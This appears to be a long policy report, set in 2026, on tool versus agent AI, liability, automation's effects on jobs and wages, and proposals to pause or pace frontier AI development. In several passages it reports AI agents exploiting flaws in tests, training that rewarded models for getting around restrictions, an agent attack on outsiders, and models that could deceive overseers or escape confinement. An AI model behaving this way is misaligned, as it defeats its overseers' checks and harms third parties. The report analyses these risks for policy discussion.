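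| Design molecules | Agent decides | AI proposes a batch, chemists select from it |
| Make and test them | Robots follow the agent's orders | Staff or robots run approved experiments |
| Interpret results and continue | Agent starts the next round | AI updates its estimates, scientists approve the next round |
| Test the drug in patients | Doctors and regulators decide | Doctors and regulators decide |

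Suppose the search takes 30 rounds of laboratory work at five days each. The agent finishes in 150 days, while the tool arrangement takes 210 if scientists need two days to review each round. Animal and human trials might then take another six years either way, so the extra 60 days lengthen the whole project by less than 3%.

Supervision takes up a larger share of the search time as the laboratory gets faster. If robots can finish a round in six hours, the agent needs only seven and a half days for the search, while the tool arrangement needs 67 and a half. Supervision still adds 60 days, but a manager will now see the robots sitting idle for most of the search. She could have the scientists approve ten rounds at once, which would cut the delay to six days. But the AI would then choose and run experiments by itself during those ten rounds, so the laboratory could drift from tools to agents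 without anyone deciding that it should.

Human review slows the laboratory down but gives it a chance to catch mistakes. An AI agent rewarded for molecules that pass a laboratory test might find some that pass only because of a flaw in the test, then spend its budget making more of them. A chemist reviewing the results could notice this after one round. Her review is worth much less if she approves whatever the AI ranks first or can't follow its reasoning. It offers no protection if she herself wants to make a poison. Aguirre points out that capable tools could replace the team of chemists that a criminal would otherwise have to recruit.

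### Building protection first

Tools that people control can still help them hurt one another, so some researchers also want to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom called this differential technological development in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. For example, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. Having a vaccine before an attack could save people who would otherwise die waiting for one, since even the COVID vaccines took nine months.

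*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of long-range missiles, which are less dangerous if an effective missile shield exists before many countries have them. The example also shows how hard it is to label a technology as protective. A country with a good shield has less to fear from retaliation, so it might be more willing to attack.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related approach called "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" stands mainly for "defensive" and "acc" for "acceleration". One of his examples is cleaner indoor air. Air filters are hard to use to harm people, and they would work even against an airborne virus that nobody has identified. Suppose each person with a new virus infects three others, and better filters and ventilation prevent 70% of those infections. Each case then leads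 to 0.9 new ones, so the outbreak shrinks.

Buterin's approach has a practical advantage over Bostrom's. A school can install filters without waiting for a treaty, whereas slowing a dangerous technology usually requires rivals to cooperate. But refitting the world's buildings would take many years, and a superhuman AI researcher may be only a year or two away.

An AI that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first, whether to fix the flaws or exploit them. Proofs that a program can't fail in certain ways favour the defender more clearly. Aguirre wants a national programme to rewrite existing software in a form that engineers can verify. This would also leave a misbehaving AI fewer ways to break into other systems.

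Nielsen thinks there could be simple recipes for catastrophe that are so hard to defend against that the only protection would be to suppress the research leading to them. People who expect superintelligence to escape control consider it a threat of this kind, because they doubt that anyone could prepare for methods no human has thought of.

### Do tools turn into agents?

People were debating whether to build AI as a tool before the technology existed. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the organisation that later became MIRI for overlooking the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it, whereas an agent would also drive there. Karnofsky thought that even a very intelligent AI could work like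 Google Maps, and that this would avoid much of the danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that a driver can judge a route because she understands roads, but may be unable to judge a superintelligence's plan for curing cancer. The AI would have to choose which of the plan's many consequences to show her, and to choose well it would need to know what people care about. On this view, a tool that advises on very hard problems needs much of the same alignment work as an agent.

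In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose to agents even if they were safer. One reason is speed, since a trader who approves every transaction will lose to a program that needs no approval. Branwen also argued that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to examine, which calculations to run and which experiments to try. Choosing well lets them learn more from the same amount of computing.

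The mathematical results of 2026 support Branwen's argument about intelligence. Claude would probably have made less progress on the Riemann hypothesis if it had answered one question at a time instead of directing its own subagents. But it needed only the freedom to direct its own calculations, not a bank account or a laboratory. Developers could in principle let an AI direct its thinking freely and still require a person to approve anything it does outside the computer. Keeping the AI confined is difficult, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

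LawZero's plans lend Branwen some support. Bengio began with a design that appealed mainly because it wasn't an agent, and within about a year he was working on a way to make it one. He has a good reason, since safe agents would be more useful and could replace unsafe ones. Other developers can give the same reason for building agents, though their safeguards are usually weaker.

### Personal agents in 2026

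Consumers got their own chance to choose in 2026. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they can send emails and buy things through accounts a user connects, and that OpenAI extended them to its $20-a-month subscribers in December. In October, Mark Zuckerberg said that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's competing agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

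Branwen predicted this. Chatbots that could draft an email or compare prices were already widely available, yet millions of people signed up for a system that would send the email and make the purchase. The companies had good reason to offer it, because an assistant is worth more to its user if it finishes the job.

The sign-up figures don't show how much control people gave up, though, since a user may connect an agent to a calendar but not to a bank account. They also don't show that agents do better work than a person with a good tool, and Epoch AI's office test gives reason to doubt it. Sign-ups show that people want convenience, which is enough for Branwen's economic argument but does little to support his technical one.

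A company that provides personal agents could also earn more by having them steer users' purchases towards its advertisers. Aguirre proposes that assistants owe their users a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation that makes a lawyer put the client's interests first. Such a duty would protect users from the company, but it wouldn't stop a user from having a loyal agent scam other people.

### Changing the incentive

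Branwen's economic argument assumes that whoever uses an agent keeps the gains and doesn't pay for most of the harm. Governments can change who pays. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A victim would have to show that the system caused the harm, but not that the developer had been careless. Developers of more limited systems would get a "safe harbour" from this liability, which would give developers a financial reason to limit at least one of the three properties.

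Suppose an agent earns its maker $100 more per customer each year than a tool that asks for approval, but causes $150 of harm to other people. Without liability, the company sells the agent. If it has to pay for the harm, the agent earns it $50 less per customer than the tool, so it sells the tool. In a January 2025 follow-up to his essay, Buterin favoured placing liability on users, because they decide how an AI is used. A business that used an agent would then have to pay for the agent's mistakes, which would give it a reason to keep a person in charge.

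Liability works much less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a system has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, the average cost to society is $1 billion a year. A company worth $500 billion would pay an average of only $50 million a year, a twentieth of that cost. Liability also fails if a catastrophe kills everyone, since no one could sue.

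A government could close some of that gap by requiring developers to buy insurance before they release a system. Patriquin reports that major insurers have already balked at covering losses from AI. If no insurer would cover the most autonomous systems, the requirement would effectively ban their sale, while tools with smaller, better understood risks could stay on the market.

Even then, a company could run its most capable agents privately to develop their successors. It would have no customers to compensate and no product to insure, and its competitors would have the same reason to do it. To prevent that, governments would need to directly limit what companies may develop, for example by capping compute.

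## Should AI replace human work or extend it?

A company that chooses an autonomous agent over a tool usually does without the person who would have used the tool. The design of AI therefore affects jobs and pay, even if every system stays under control and AGI never arrives.

### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game", which a machine wins if people can't tell its answers from a human's. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI researchers have aimed at imitation ever since, and that this has hurt workers.

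A machine that copies what a worker does substitutes for her and pushes her pay down, but one that does what no person can, such as searching billions of web pages, can make her work more valuable. For example, an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Brynjolfsson thinks that extending people's abilities has mattered far more than replacing them for most of the past two centuries, during which median wages rose more than tenfold.

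Workers who can be replaced also lose bargaining power. A company needs the knowledge in its employees' heads and can't own it, so they can insist on good pay and some say in decisions. They lose that leverage once the company has copied their knowledge into software it owns. A government could still share out the wealth, but people whose work nobody needed would struggle to stop it from reversing that policy, or to improve their position, because they would have lost their bargaining power.

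Brynjolfsson also argues that AI that imitates human work creates less wealth than AI that extends it. Suppose the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had free clay pots and no need to work, but their health and living standards would have stayed far below ours, because most of the value created since came from new goods.

This is a good argument against machines that only repeat existing work, but it is weaker against AGI, which could also automate invention and might eventually give the Greeks antibiotics. The argument about bargaining power gets stronger as AI improves, because people have even less to offer that others need once machines can invent.

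### How output can rise while wages fall

Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's 27 or so tasks, so a machine that does it well doesn't replace the radiologist. Daron Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo therefore built a model around tasks instead of jobs. In their model, automation moves a task from people to machines. This raises output, which tends to raise wages, but it also reduces people's share of the work and so their share of the income. New tasks that only people can do increase both shares.

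To see how the effects can combine, suppose an economy has ten tasks and spends a tenth of its income on each. Ten people work on each of seven tasks, and machines do the other three. Output is 100, so the 70 workers together earn 70, or 1 each.

Machines then take over two more tasks and do exactly as much as the 20 people who used to do them. Those people move to the five remaining tasks, which now have 14 workers each, 40% more than before. Since each task has a weight of one-tenth, output rises by a factor of 1.4^(5/10), to 118. But people now do only half the tasks, so they share 59 instead of 70, and the wage falls from 1 to 0.85. The machines' owners nearly double their income, from 30 to 59.

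| Situation | Output | Workers' share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 70% | 1.00 |
| Machines match the 20 workers | 118 | 50% | 0.85 |
| Machines do twice as much | 136 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Machines do three times as much | 147 | 50% | 1.05 |
| Machines match the workers, then two new human tasks replace two machine tasks | 118 (assumed) | 70% | 1.18 |

Without new tasks, wages recover only if the machines do at least 2.3 times as much as the people they replaced. Automation that is only slightly better than people is therefore worse for workers than automation that is much better. For example, a customer-service bot that is slightly cheaper than a clerk takes over the clerk's task but adds little to the economy.

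*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) finds both effects in British history. Textile factories greatly increased output but mostly needed cheap, unskilled labour, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early 19th century. Wages eventually rose as railways, new manufacturing industries and offices created skilled work. By one estimate, more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that didn't exist in 1940.

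New work doesn't always go to the people who lost the old work. After 1980, automation in the United States mostly took production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required more education. Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

### Why companies might replace too many people

A company that automates a job doesn't pay for most of the harm to the worker's family and town. That alone could lead companies to automate more than is good for society, and US tax law adds to the incentive. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and employers also pay payroll taxes on their staff.

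Suppose taxes add 25% to the cost of employing someone and 5% to the cost of a machine. A worker who costs $100 before tax then costs $125, while a machine that costs $115 before tax costs about $121. A company buys the machine, even though the worker is cheaper before tax.

Managers may also automate to avoid sharing profits. Suppose a company makes $100 million from a product and has to pay $40 million of it to skilled staff it can't replace. If automation cuts the total to $90 million and the staff's share to $10 million, shareholders gain $20 million while the economy loses $10 million. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

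Researchers have their own reasons to imitate people. A professor who asks a student to build a system that matches a human skill knows it can be done, because people already do it. The pursuit of AGI goes beyond imitation and makes replacement part of the goal. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Companies that sell AI have built their businesses around automation, and start-ups that hope to sell to them or be bought by them tend to follow. Customers like automation too, because wages are usually a company's biggest cost and managers can easily measure how much they save by automating a task. Working out what new work staff could do with AI takes longer and may mean reorganising the whole business.

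These reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured how large the bias is. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that they have only anecdotal evidence that too much AI investment goes into automation.

### Proposals for AI that helps workers

In a February 2026 paper updating their 2023 policy memo, Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first tells an untrained person which screw to turn, so airlines can stop paying for training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, but also helps novices compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft. They count only the third as clearly good for workers, because it prepares people for new work that almost nobody does yet.

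Some existing tools come close to AI that extends human work. One at the electrical company Schneider Electric suggests repairs and drafts maintenance reports, and it reportedly halved the time engineers spend on each report. A Chinese delivery platform gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot that converts text to speech and speech to text, so they could phone customers. The chatbot closed the gap between their customer reviews and those of other couriers.

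Acemoglu and colleagues make nine proposals for getting more tools like these, several of which use public money. Government insurance programmes pay for about $2.1 trillion of American health care a year, and officials could use that spending to favour AI that helps nurses take on harder work. They could do the same for teachers in public schools. Governments would hire AI experts to guide this spending, direct research grants towards collaboration between people and AI, and run prize competitions so that officials don't have to choose the winners in advance.

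Other proposals would change the rules for everyone. Congress would tax labour and machines equally, and regulators would stop dominant AI companies from buying or driving out rivals with different business models. Workers would get a say in how employers use AI and some ownership of their expertise, so that a company couldn't freely train a model on the work of the people it planned to replace. States would also loosen licensing rules, because a nurse with a good diagnostic tool gains little if the law reserves diagnosis for doctors.

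### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest warning sign is that employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

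Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4% across all ages, and base pay barely differed between more and less exposed jobs. Employers cut hiring rather than laying more people off.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested the distinction that *The Turing Trap* draws, using Anthropic's records of whether people had Claude do a task for them or worked on it with Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over. Employment was flat or rising where users mostly collaborated, especially for older workers. This supports the idea that how people use AI affects employment, though the two groups of occupations may differ in other ways.

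Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT. Many of them also require degrees, and adjusting for education cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap, which between 2022 and 2024 was 13 points in that sample but about 2 in a national survey.

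European evidence is just as mixed. In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations since late 2022 and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Bertheau's *L’IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (2026). Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports a 14% fall in full-time employment of Germans aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations. Yet total German employment grew by 1.8% in the most exposed occupations and shrank by 6.4% in the least exposed.

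Infobae also describes a study by Eurofound, an EU agency, that covered all 27 EU countries and found no disproportionate effect on the young. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025. For those aged 30 to 49, it fell from 10.2% to 8.9%, a slightly larger proportional drop.

The best test of whether AI is responsible comes from Denmark, because researchers there know which employers use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) updates an earlier study of chatbots and pay, covering 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, and still finds no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT arrived, and could rule out average changes in earnings or hours larger than 2%. Early-career employment fell in exposed Danish occupations too, but employers that encouraged chatbot use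 did not account for the decline.

That makes it harder to blame AI. Some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, but a weaker economy or lasting effects of the pandemic could also explain the pattern. Humlum and Vestergaard also found early signs of new tasks, such as checking AI output. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, compared with 8% elsewhere. But the data end in 2024, before most companies had AI agents.

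Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no statistically significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. They compared these graduates with recent graduates in earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. The result is consistent with the payroll study, since a graduate who can't find a job exposed to AI may take a different one or stay in education.

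The evidence on wages is less settled. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations. It found that real wages grew more slowly where people used AI most, but found no effect on employment. These findings are nearly the reverse of the payroll result.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive, partly because researchers disagree about which jobs are exposed. It also cites work suggesting that rising interest rates explain the fall in job advertisements better than ChatGPT does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fairly reply that adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their result, and that the gap kept widening after rates fell. On balance, entry-level hiring has weakened in many exposed occupations and AI may be part of the reason, but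 AI hasn't caused mass unemployment.

### Can anyone choose the direction?

The same technology can extend a job or degrade it. Acemoglu and colleagues describe Empowerment Companion, an assistant that guides cleaners through tasks and checks their work, and compare it with the app Amazon uses to direct, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ little technically. They can't say whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance too.

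A tool that helps its user can still reduce the number of jobs. Suppose an accountant can do twice as much work with AI and halves her prices. If clients buy 50% more accounting, the profession needs a quarter fewer accountants, but if they buy three times as much, it needs 50% more. Jet engines made pilots far more productive, and airlines hired more of them because many more people wanted to fly. The engineers who design a tool usually can't know whether it will increase or reduce the number of jobs.

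The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, complains that he can't tell what "pro-worker AI" means, even after reading the paper that defines it. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that the effects of technology on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that no federal plan could control.

The objection is strong against subsidies for particular products, because officials would have to predict who gains and loses from each one. It is much weaker against taxing labour and machines equally, which would remove an existing distortion without such predictions. Brynjolfsson prefers broad training and tax incentives to specific mandates for this reason. Purchases by public hospitals and schools fall in between, since these institutions have to buy some kind of AI anyway and can ask their staff what would help.

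### When AI does every task better

New tasks protect wages only while people do them better or more cheaply than machines. An AGI could learn new tasks as soon as they appeared. People might still find work, because computing power is limited and its owners might save it for the most valuable jobs. But few employers would pay a person more than the AI would cost for the same work. If that cost fell to a dollar an hour, wages would fall too, except where customers insisted on a human.

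Acemoglu and colleagues answer that AGI is a distant goal and that it would be foolish to treat it as certain. The first claim looks doubtful given the forecasts of November 2026, but the second is sensible. Better tools for nurses would be useful during any wait for AGI, and for much longer if the forecasts are wrong.

If AGI arrives, redistribution will matter more than the design of tools. In the ten-task example, a tax of about 18% on the machine owners' income would bring workers back to 70 and still leave the owners with 48, compared with their original 30, so everyone could gain from automation. But if machines did all ten tasks, all of the workers' income would come from the tax, and they could no longer threaten to strike if the owners got it repealed.

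Brynjolfsson points to free trade as a warning. Economists expected the winners to compensate the workers who lost their jobs, but the winners gained political power and largely didn't. Extending human work now would therefore support wages for a few years and also keep workers in a position to demand a share of the gains. A government that expects AGI has good reason to write that share into law while employers still need workers.

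## Should development be paused, paced or prohibited?

Laws on wages, liability and safe design take years to write, and some forecasters expect AI that can do AI research on its own by the end of 2027. Many people who want such laws therefore want development to slow or stop in the meantime. Since 2023 they have published several appeals with similar names but very different demands.

### What each proposal asks for

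In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter proposed that the laboratories use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk. No leading company announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

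The institute's October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Development of less capable models could continue. A ban on those terms might last for decades, because researchers disagree so widely about the danger, and the statement didn't specify who would decide that a consensus existed.

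Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' statement of 28 July 2026, asks for much less. It calls on the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to slow automated AI research, in case they are needed. No company would have to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

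| Proposal | Who should act | What they should do | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of March 2023 | AI laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Statement of October 2025 | Nobody named | Prohibit superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US government, working with other countries | Develop ways to slow automated AI research | No slowdown requested yet |
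| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | US government | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Ban permanent; pause until federal rules exist |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | US lawmakers and regulators | Make companies wait, pass tests and admit evaluators | Model by model, as safety measures catch up |

The July statement's modest request helped it attract people the other statements hadn't. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* lists OpenAI's and Meta's chief scientists among 1,224 signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. By one count he reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. That is too few to show what most employees think, but the signatories include many of the people who run the research.

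Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording was too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether it's time to act.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei wrote in September that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had models that could do both, and AI was speeding up its own development. The Hugging Face attack convinced him that safety work was falling behind.

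Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with China. The talks with China would start with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and move on to testing before release. A limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement might follow. The last and hardest agreement would be a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely because it would be hard to verify, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

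On 30 November he outlined a law based on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test each model, and the government can block its training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
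4. A company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that exceed them without good enough safety and security measures.

The fifth principle goes further than the second because the agency could block a model that posed no imminent danger. Amodei still opposes a general halt, partly because he thinks AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

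### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published.

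Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company, but the company chose them. Amodei's model is bank supervision, but Aditya Sinha points out in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that bank examiners work for the supervisor. An evaluator who depends on a company's invitation has a reason to avoid offending it. A law could remove that problem by having the government choose and pay the evaluators.

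OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same kind of access on 12 September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers them good choices but says the arrangement gives them less access than employees have. OpenAI's leaders have since also proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

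Anthropic has also slowed some work. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, and promised to try waiting 14 days before using new models for AI research. Neither company stopped releasing frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month as Amodei's second essay, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno noted. Google, whose DeepMind chief had endorsed the first essay, released four models in seven weeks that autumn, according to Artificial Analysis, which tests models.

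Releases are an imperfect measure of pace, because a company may finish training a model months before releasing it. A slowdown that began in September might not show up in products until 2027. But by December, customers and investors had seen no sign of one.

### Couldn't the companies just slow down?

The day after the first essay, David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. In a post quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that their two companies have a duopoly on frontier AI and can slow its development without anyone's permission. He added that they have a selfish reason to do so, since a damaging cyberattack by their models could bring huge lawsuits and customers prefer reliable products. If they refused to slow down without the regulation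 they wanted, he would conclude that they wanted an advantage over competitors.

Sacks is right that a company can delay its own models, as Anthropic later proved by delaying its pretraining. But the duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI was already fragile. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis' index on 28 October, so a pause by the other two companies alone would have left Google free to lead.

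The selfish reasons are also weaker than he suggests. Sinha notes that OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders instead of OpenAI's customers, who therefore had little reason to switch to another supplier. The victims can sue, but only after they have been harmed.

Much of the argument depends on antitrust law. In the United States, a company may restrict its own output, but competitors who agree to restrict theirs risk being treated as a cartel. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this risk may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when doing so is clearly beneficial. After Anthropic called in June 2026 for a coordinated way to pause, Felstead (2026) added in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

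On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

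Antitrust law allows a company to slow down alone, which companies find hardest because the one that slows may lose its position. They would find it easier to agree that each will slow down if the others do, but such an agreement could violate antitrust law. A statute requiring a slowdown would avoid this problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another. Antitrust is therefore a better argument for Amodei's legislation than for his voluntary coordination.

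### What would an extra year or two achieve?

Amodei mainly argues that having an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time to operate more carefully, research alignment, develop better tests, and study what happens inside models (interpretability).

The incidents of 2026 give the claim some support. Anthropic is now fixing or removing training environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions. A chatbot from 2023 could hardly have exposed that fault, because it couldn't do much on a website. Faults also take time to find. Anthropic didn't discover one January break-in until August, and it took two months to discover the false police tip. A 14-day wait would have ended well before either discovery.

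Current models may also help with alignment research. One commenter Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. He thought six extra months might now decide the outcome. This is only an anecdote, and people tend to overestimate such speedups, as METR found at Anthropic.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Companies have had capable chatbots to study for four years, yet METR attributed Anthropic's low level of risk mainly to what its models couldn't do. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July statement as Xerxes wrote that we can test whether an AI behaves well, but not whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. More time with today's models may not solve that problem, because a smarter model could have better reasons to misbehave and better ways to hide it.

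Companies also can't always let researchers study the most informative models. OpenAI told Fortune that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack and restricted researchers' access to it. That was a sensible security measure, but it makes it harder for researchers to learn from the model.

We have no measurements of how quickly safety research reduces the danger, so we can only work out what different rates would imply. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects that making the risk very small will take many years. The table shows how much of the original risk extra time would remove at the rate from Gan's scenario, in which a company devotes all its computing power to safety, and at two slower rates chosen for illustration.

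| Extra time | Danger halves every 2.9 months | Every 18 months | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 2 months | 38% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 year | 94% | 37% | 13% |
| 2 years | 99.7% | 60% | 24% |

At the two faster rates, one or two years would make a big difference. At the slowest rate, Amodei's "greatly reduce" is an exaggeration, but a year would still cut a 10% risk of extinction to 8.7%. That is over three times the cut needed to justify a year's delay if AGI would save half the people who die each year, so someone can doubt Amodei's claim and still support the delay.

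### How much time would the proposals buy?

The measures Amodei has described in most detail would delay AI progress by much less than a year. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. These estimates are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs.

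A simple calculation shows why the later milestone moves more. Suppose AI does all the research, and progress is proportional to the ability of the model doing it. Without a wait, ability grows exponentially at a rate k. With a wait of w, researchers have to use the model from w earlier, and the growth rate falls to the value of λ that satisfies

λ = k·e^(−λw)

A 75-day wait slows progress most when self-improvement is fastest. If ability would otherwise double every six months, the wait lengthens the doubling time to 7.5 months, a modest change. If ability would otherwise double every month, the doubling time becomes 2.2 months, so progress runs at less than half the speed. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

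But growth is still exponential in both cases. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. To gain a year or two, the agency would have to make the wait much longer or block models for long periods under the fifth principle.

The wait could help safety more than these delays suggest if safety researchers could use the new model in the meantime. Hot Air's summary mentions likely exceptions for work on alignment and security. These would give safety researchers a head start of two or three months with every new model. They would also give companies a reason to relabel other work as alignment or security, because a method that makes an agent more reliable usually makes it more useful too.

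### Does progress pile up during a pause?

Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year. If developers stop training for two years while chip factories keep working, the first run after the pause could use 16 times as much computing power as the last one before it. The pause could therefore make development more dangerous, because people would have to manage a far more capable model without having studied the one in between.

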